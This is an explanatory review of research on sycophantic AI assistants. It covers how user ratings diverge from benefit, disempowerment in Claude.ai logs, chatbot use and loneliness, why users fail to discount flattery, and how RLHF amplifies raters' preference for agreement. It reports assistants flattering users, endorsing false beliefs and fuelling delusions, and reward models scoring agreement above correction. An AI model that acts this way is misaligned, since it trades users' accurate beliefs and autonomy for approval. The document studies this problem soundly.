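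The first trial's slowdown therefore probably doesn't hold for tools from late 2025 onwards, but its finding about perception is harder to dismiss. METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable, and some developers now report very large gains. If the 10 returning developers still believed the tools saved them 20% of their time, they would have been about right this time, but the same belief was wrong by 39 percentage points a few months earlier. A company can't learn whether its tool speeds people up or slows them down from a rating that is equally favourable in both cases.

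Refusing to work without AI is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up, since these developers gave up paid work to do it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. They may well be right that AI makes them faster, but METR's data can't confirm it, because the developers with the highest hopes for AI are also the most likely to be missing from the experiment.

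Records from companies' software systems avoid this selection problem because they include people who would never join an experiment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, compares such records with surveys in which most developers felt AI had made them more productive. By May 2026, a data set from the company Faros AI covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per accepted change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

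These figures don't show that AI caused the bugs, because the tools weren't randomly assigned and teams that adopted them may also have changed in other ways. But they suggest one reason a developer and her employer could disagree about the same assistant. She may be right that she finishes her own work sooner, while a colleague spends the afternoon reviewing it, and only she is likely to be asked whether the assistant's answer was helpful.

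## What do ratings and usage in real products show?

Most of the experiments so far gave people a topic or a task. Records from real products show what people ask when they choose the subject themselves, and which conversations they choose to rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched records from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for conversations that could mislead users or take decisions out of their hands, and checked how users had rated those conversations.

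### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call this harm disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values or what she did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to have one of these effects.

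Reality distortion potential means the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs. Anthropic's summary of the paper gives the example of a user who has common symptoms and fears a rare disease, and an assistant that confirms the diagnosis without caveats. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong. For example, a user in a conflict over a sister's wedding keeps asking whether she was wrong, is selfish or should feel guilty. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by having the assistant write their messages to a partner and sending them unchanged.

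These categories overlap with sycophancy, but they also cover answers that don't flatter the user. In one of the researchers' examples of mild value judgment distortion potential, a user asks whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant firmly replies that it was disrespectful and immature. By that standard, both answers to the woman who quarrelled with her sister could count, since the balanced one also assigns blame and tells her what to do. If users rate such conversations highly, they may like clear verdicts as much as agreement.

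The researchers started with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,000. The last column of the table counts conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or done something they regretted.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
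|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

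The exact rates are uncertain. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales to check the grading, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to measure the false alarm rate for something that happens once in 1,300 conversations. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the severe reality cases would be mistakes. In the other direction, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

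Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found the same concentration in personal topics. Roughly 6% of a million conversations were requests for guidance on what to do next. According to a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), 9% of those included sycophantic behaviour, with higher shares for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Sycophantic guidance therefore occurred in about one in 185 of all conversations, so ordinary sycophancy in advice seems to be several times more common than any of the severe cases above.

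### Which conversations get a thumbs-up

Claude.ai users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this. The paper shows the size of the differences only in a chart, but they can't exceed about 20 percentage points because the overall rate is already near 80%.

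This is the most direct evidence so far that approval and benefit can diverge in a real product. But the comparison is between different conversations, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. People who ask an assistant about a personal crisis may also be more grateful for any reply than people who ask about a spreadsheet. The researchers report that the pattern was consistent across subject areas, so a simple difference in topics is unlikely to explain it.

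Timing could account for part of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common over that period, especially after May. The paper compares their ratings with a single baseline for the whole period, so their rate is higher partly because more of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. But even if all of them dated from June 2025 or later, timing would explain only about three percentage points of the difference.

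Ratings differed in conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline when users seemed to have made value judgments or taken actions that weren't their own, but above it when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings may partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, rather than people changing their minds once they saw the consequences. Anthropic's summary describes the pattern as reversing, but the researchers often relied on the user's expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Somebody who has just complained to the assistant about its advice will probably not give it a thumbs-up. People who sent a drafted message and were pleased with the result, or who regretted it and never returned to the conversation, would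 be missing from this group. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers found no clear example on which to check that classifier.

The cases of false belief are more informative. Some users came to believe that relatives or government agencies were spying on them after Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Their high ratings were probably sincere, since a user who still believes the assistant was right has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

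The rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 is hard to interpret because these ratings come only from users who chose to give them. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or better models may have led to fewer complaints about technical failures, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

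Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude models graded conversations with Claude. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, though the team published its grading instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis. Anthropic has an interest in finding that harm is rare, so the low rates deserve more suspicion than the ratings result, which is unflattering to the company. The researchers also tested a model that predicts people's preferences and found no strong preference for disempowering answers, so the pattern in the thumbs-up data may not fully carry over to training.

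### Four weeks of daily chats

Logs from a single conversation can't show whether somebody is lonelier a month later. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (anything the person liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

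The randomly assigned format clearly affected how much people used the chatbot. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. The differences were small, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

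Matching text and voice users on daily minutes undoes some of the benefit of assigning them at random. The voices themselves made people talk for longer, so a text user and a voice user with the same daily minutes may be different kinds of people. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

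In the study's best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and were more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people an amount of use. A bad month could have led people both to withdraw from friends and to talk to ChatGPT more. Use also varied widely, from one minute a day to nearly 28.

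The outcomes associated with heavier use varied by group. The advantages of voice over text shrank as people used the chatbot more, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less than heavy users of text. The differences between personal and freely chosen topics disappeared with heavy use. Among people assigned impersonal topics, which most resemble ordinary requests to an assistant, heavier use was associated with a larger increase in dependence, so the worst results for dependence under heavy use did not come from talking about feelings.

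Fang and colleagues also asked participants at the end of the study what they thought of the chatbot. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. Those who thought it cared about their troubles socialized more with other people. A company would welcome both opinions, but the first was associated with worse outcomes and the second with a better one. Neither correlation shows what caused what.

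### A year with AI companions

Many people use chatbots mainly for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and then 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. At the second survey, people who used it more intensively, shared more with it or relied on it more for companionship tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower well-being.

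The evidence that Character.AI keeps its users while making them worse off is thin. How people used it at the time of the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later. Their earlier use was linked to it only indirectly, through their use at the time of the second survey. The researchers measured that later use at the same time as well-being, so unhappiness could equally have driven the use. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

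### Two weeks without AI

If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, giving it up should make them less lonely, and heavy users should benefit most. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

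Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. They saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change detectably.

Contrary to the second prediction, people who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from stopping than those who had spent less. This suggests that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the four-week study partly reflects the kind of people who use chatbots heavily. The result doesn't rule out an effect of heavy use, because Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of how long they used AI and excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. People whose accounts were older did gain more, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around the assistant.

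The participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. All of them were also willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would have refused. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. But by then 34% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 24% of the other group, so the people remaining in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

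About 8% of those in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversations. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

If people ask AI instead of other people, ratings of answers could not capture what they lose. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT how to fix a formula and gets a correct one has good reason to give it a thumbs-up. But he also didn't ask a colleague, and nothing in the conversation would remind him of that when he rates the answer.

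## Why do users not correct for flattery themselves?

Most people discount a salesman's compliments because they know what he wants. If users were equally suspicious of an assistant's agreement, flattery would earn it few good ratings and do little harm. But a user can correct for flattery only if she notices it and knows how much it has shaped what she has read, so even a perfectly logical user can fail to correct for it.

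### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain why users do not correct for flattery, using the example of a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. She tells an assistant what she suspects, and it responds with evidence that fits. She assumes this evidence is a fair sample.

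Suppose the woman whose sister missed their father's birthday thinks at first that carelessness and a good reason are equally likely. She tells the assistant that she suspects carelessness. From what she has told it, the assistant picks out five independent facts, such as an earlier birthday her sister forgot, that are each twice as likely if the sister was careless as if she had a good reason. Each fact doubles the odds of carelessness, which rise from 1:1 to 32:1, so the woman is now 97% sure (32/33) that her sister was careless. If she had suspected a good reason, five facts chosen to support that would have made her 97% sure of it. Her conclusion depends on what she suspected at the start, whatever her sister did.

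The woman's arithmetic is right, but she wrongly assumes that the sample is fair. Suppose two thirds of the facts about her sister would point to carelessness if the sister was careless, and one third would if she had a good reason. In a fair sample of five facts, all five would point to carelessness 13% of the time if the sister was careless and 0.4% of the time if she wasn't, a ratio of 32 to 1. But an assistant that looks for facts pointing to carelessness can find five in either case, so finding them is not evidence that the sister was careless. If the woman knew this, she would stay at even odds.

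If people in her position were evenly split between the two suspicions, half would end up 97% sure of the truth and half would end up 97% sure of a falsehood. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, averaged over many users, the probability given to each hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before it, although individual users become more certain. With a fair sample, more evidence would bring them closer to the truth.

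All five facts could be true, so checking them would only reassure the woman. However, the argument assumes that the assistant chooses only evidence that fits, which Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant did not do.

### A guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Between rounds they saw another sequence that fit the rule.

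| How the assistant chose the sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule nearly five times as often as those who used the default model, which had no instructions on how to choose sequences. Users of the default model also became slightly more confident, though 94% of them were wrong. In a fifth group, whose assistant had instructions to make users feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule.

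Contrary to one of the predictions, sequences that contradicted people's guesses did not help significantly more than sequences that fitted them. Batista and Griffiths's example of a contradicting sequence, 2-8-14, may suggest why. It rules out "up by two" but still rises in equal steps, so it could lead people to another rule that is too narrow.

More people dropped out of the random group than the others, and some of them were probably stuck. About 16% of that group did not give a final confidence rating. If all of them had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would have been about 25%, still four times the rate with the default model. It's unclear whether the default model was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest it may have taken a stated guess as a request for examples. The effect on the user is the same, but training a model to flatter less might not fix it.

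### Users who know about the flattery

The woman in the example would have stayed at even odds if she had known how the assistant chose its facts. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to test how much such knowledge helps. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and he continued to spiral even after he began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him.

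The simulated user starts out thinking each answer to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, is equally likely. In each of 100 rounds, she gives an opinion and the chatbot responds with one of two pieces of evidence. Sometimes it chooses or invents whatever best supports her opinion. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

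A user who believed the chatbot was impartial almost never did so when it was impartial, but did so in half of the conversations when it always flattered her. When the researchers allowed it to report only true facts, this happened less often but did not stop, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

Another simulated user knew that the chatbot might flatter her and estimated from its replies how often it did. She was misled far less often. She detected a chatbot that flattered her in most of its replies, but one that did so in 10% to 50% of them still misled her more often than an impartial one. A flattering chatbot that reported only true facts misled her more often than one that could invent facts, probably because the flattery was harder to detect.

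Even an ideal reasoner can't fully discount flattery, but the remaining risk is small. Someone whose confidence is justified is wrong about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. A user who starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and who correctly understands how the chatbot works, therefore has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of flattery she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very low rate can harm many people when a billion use a service.

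They treat the ideal reasoner as the upper limit on how well real people can do. That is true within the model, where the simulated user knows exactly how strong each piece of evidence is but has nobody else to ask. Real users are worse at probability, but they can ask other people, so the limit may not apply to them.

### Warning labels

If knowing about flattery protects the simulated user, a warning might protect real users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from the *Science* experiments. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, another warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third gave that warning and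 added that this harms relationships and well-being.

The banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, the kind of disclosure recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective, trust it less and feel less inclined to return. But people still felt just as well understood, and the warnings did not reliably make them less sure that they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship.

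The warnings had little effect on anything, so the contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, and only the first change was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues decided before the experiment that they would conclude a label made no meaningful difference if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15. For the effect of the explicit warnings on people's belief that they were right, they could not rule out an improvement of up to about 0.2, so that result is inconclusive. An improvement of 0.2 would still be only a third of the gap between the sycophantic and critical assistants in the live chat of the *Science* paper.

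### Noticing flattery

People can easily spot strong flattery in somebody else's conversation. In two studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, nearly 300 people each read a conversation and rated the chatbot's behavior. The chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The effect sizes were 2.32 and 1.57, which means that a randomly chosen rater of a flattering chatbot would give a higher sycophancy score than a randomly chosen rater of a challenging one about 95% of the time in the first study and 87% in the second.

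Flattery was easier for these raters to notice because the two chatbots were extreme opposites, the questionnaire asked directly about flattery, and the conversation was not about them. People seem to notice it much less in their own conversations. Participants in the *Science* experiments described the sycophantic and critical assistants as fair or unbiased about equally often. No study has asked both the user and outside readers about the same chat, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from having a stake in the conversation.

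*Invisible Saboteurs* suggests another reason why users may miss flattery. Bo and colleagues designed two chatbots to differ only when the user was mistaken. On test questions that contained a misconception, a judging model found the less sycophantic chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the other's 23%. On questions without one, the two did about equally well. A user who is right gets good answers from both, so she can't learn from those answers how the chatbot behaves when she is wrong. To find out, she would have to ask about something she knows to be false.

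Some users do correct for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. One user proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to other chatbots, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed itself when they pushed back. The most obvious sign was praise at the start of an answer. People who discuss flattery on such a forum have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many users never do.

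Some of users' remedies for flattery would work better than others. One user skips the compliments and looks for the content, but the content includes the selected facts, and facts moved opinions in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Another user asks neutral questions that don't reveal which answer he hopes for. For example, he asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana made him ill. This fits Batista and Griffiths' argument, since an assistant can't choose evidence to suit a guess it hasn't seen. But the neutral question also leaves out the symptom, which the assistant may need to know.

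### When flattery lowers trust

Blatant flattery can reduce users' trust in an assistant. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version built to agree with whatever answer they gave first. They had to use the assistant for the first question, but it was optional for the other two. Of those given ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those given the agreeing version.

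This is probably a better test of a useless assistant than of a subtly flattering one. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, and she had to exclude 70 other participants, including some whose chatbot had failed to agree as instructed. The assistant repeated participants' guesses, so the 58% who followed it were also keeping their own answers and may not have really relied on it. Of 16 people who used it throughout without learning the correct answers, 15 said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate. They may have kept using it because it was easy and the rules forbade them to look anything up.

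In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version either adapted its arguments to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, from 1 to 7.

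| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Compliments made the adapting assistant seem fake, but with a neutral tone it seemed more genuine than the balanced one. In a statistical analysis, these differences in perceived authenticity carried over to trust. The effects were small and each group had only about 56 people, but they fit what *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found. Its raters trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. If a company made its assistant praise users less but agree with them just as much, users might trust it more, although its advice would be no better.

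### Agreement as a sign of competence

Trusting an adviser who agrees with you can be reasonable. Suppose a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and her adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or bad (right half the time). A good adviser would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a bad one 50% of the time. If the adviser agrees, she should be about 60% sure that it is good, and if it disagrees, about 34%. This inference works if the adviser forms its own view, but an assistant that repeats her answer will look competent whatever it knows.

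The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People in the *Science* experiments trusted the sycophantic assistant's competence more, but they may have liked it and so rated everything about it more highly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how sure people were of their own view. If the first explanation is right, agreement should raise trust most among those who are confident.

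### Feeling understood

People may also recognise flattery and still be moved by it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which computer-generated flattery pleased people even when they knew it was insincere or inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that their warnings may have changed what people thought of the chatbot, while the feeling of being understood, which the warnings left intact, continued to affect how they saw the conflict. Several experiments show that sycophantic assistants make people feel understood, but none has varied that feeling separately from the agreement, so it is a plausible reason why people don't correct for flattery but has not been tested directly.

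Some users don't want to correct for flattery. Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in about 10% of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9.5%, but their keyword count is too rough to show which view is more common. One user who identified as a mental-health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it takes to seek help. Others said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis.

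### Consequences that come late or affect others

People could learn to discount flattery if they saw its consequences. Carro told half of her participants the correct answer after each question. Among those with the agreeing assistant, self-reported trust fell significantly in the half who learned the answers, but not in the other half. Each half had only about 25 people, so this is weak evidence that feedback matters. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players got feedback after every round and learned when to rely on the agent, which also suggests that feedback helps.

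Users who get advice about a quarrel seldom get feedback on how it turned out, least of all for the other person. They are unlikely to correct for harm they never hear about, but nobody has tested whether this is why they don't correct for flattery. An experiment would have to tell some users how the advice turned out, including for the other person, and see whether they then relied on the assistant less.

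## How do ratings come to shape what an assistant says?

When users enjoy flattery or don't notice it, they give flattering answers higher ratings, and training on those ratings makes flattery more common. Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences, so that a kind of answer only slightly more than half of them like becomes nearly the only kind the assistant gives.

### From choices to scores

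RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions, usually because the company has trained it to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many questions, and a rater picks the better one from each pair.

The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score (r) that predicts these choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

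P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scores, like the choices they are based on, only rank the answers against each other. The formula also leaves out raters' reasons. If people choose the validating answer about the sister because it is comforting, its score rises as much as if they had chosen it because it was right.

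Finally, the company trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant trained only for high scores can drift towards odd answers that exploit them. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward is needed to justify a given change.

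### From 57% to 95%

Suppose the starting model gives the woman who quarrelled with her sister the validating answer half the time and the balanced answer the other half. The validating answer's score is 0.3 higher, so about 57 raters in 100 choose it, since sigmoid(0.3) is 0.57. The penalty weight is 0.1.

If the trained assistant gives the validating answer with probability p, it gains 0.3 × p in average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.1 × [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)]. Always validating gains 0.300 with a penalty of 0.069, for a net of 0.231. The best net, 0.236, comes from validating about 95% of the time, which gains about 0.286 with a penalty of 0.050. In general, the best solution multiplies the original odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(score gap / λ), where λ is the penalty weight. With a gap of 0.3 and λ of 0.1, that factor is e^3, or about 20, so even odds become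 20 to 1.

The result depends on the penalty weight and on how often the starting model validated the user:

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give the validating and the balanced answer, a penalty weight of 1 leads it to validate the user exactly as often as raters chose validation. Lower weights exaggerate the raters' preference. At 0.1, the assistant would give the balanced answer only about one time in twenty, although 43% of raters preferred it.

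This example assumes that agreement earns the same bonus on every question, that the reward model has learned raters' preferences exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution. In practice, companies combine several scores and stop training before it reaches that solution. The example also assumes that the two answers are equally good in other respects. If raters gave accuracy a bonus of 0.5 and only the balanced answer was accurate, the validating answer would score 0.2 lower. Training would then divide its odds by e^2, reducing its share from 50% to 12%. So the same training can make an assistant more honest if raters reward accuracy more than agreement.

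### When training increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition under which training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. For questions that reveal a false belief, the paper divides the starting model's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the endorsing answers. Here r is an answer's reward and β is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a weight of 0.1 is a β of 10.

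This differs from having a higher average score, because the exponential gives great weight to the best-scoring answers. Suppose half of all answers are balanced and score 0.1. The other half are validating, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% are charming enough to score 1. The balanced answers have the higher average (0.1 against 0.05). Training with a penalty weight of 1 makes validating answers slightly less common, but a weight of 0.1 raises their share to more than 99% of all answers, nearly all of them charming ones. A company that checked only average scores, or first tried a round of training with a high penalty weight, would not expect this increase.

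Rare answers can also have the opposite effect. If nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, agreeing answers still win most comparisons. But their average score is slightly lower than the correction's, because a near-certain defeat lowers a score far more than a narrow win raises it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. They then had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and on those questions training would push the assistant towards the error.

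They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way to optimize for reward without further training. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, matching the mathematical prediction. But the experiment covers only questions with a known answer, and personal advice has no known answers from which a reward model could learn to prefer corrections.

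The analysis also suggests a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the sisters example, a deduction of 0.3 would cancel the bonus and leave the assistant validating as often as before training. This would require a reliable detector of undue agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect one could teach the assistant to exploit its mistakes.

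### Do raters prefer agreement?

The example's bonus of 0.3 was invented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the classic attempt to measure the real one in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the others constant. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

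Even the largest of these effects, a win rate of 56%, corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that gap would move an assistant from an even split between two responses to giving the higher-scoring one about 92% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 common misconceptions into users' questions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't held the false beliefs themselves and had no internet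 access, so they were probably responding more to how convincing an answer was than to the pleasure of being agreed with.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, while using that model to pick the best-scoring of several answers reduced others. Sycophancy was already present before this training, so ratings were not its only source.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, suggests that the preference is less consistent than this early work implied. It examined three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. The second collection contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. The third, Community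 Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. An AI grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user. The last column of the table leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

| Data set | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
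| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly call the preference weak, since most choices in two of the three data sets were between equally agreeable answers. But when the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in two of the three data sets, slightly more often than in the worked example. A weak preference can therefore still have a strong effect on the assistant.

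Much of this agreement was deserved, however, because raters often preferred the more agreeable answer when the user was right. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the results differed between data sets. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points. These subsets may be small, since the researchers reported any with more than 100 comparisons.

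A reward model trained on such data might learn that raters like agreement with users who are right, in which case training should do little harm. But it might instead learn the simpler rule that raters like agreement in general, and then it would score undeserved agreement highly too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this second possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to test it.

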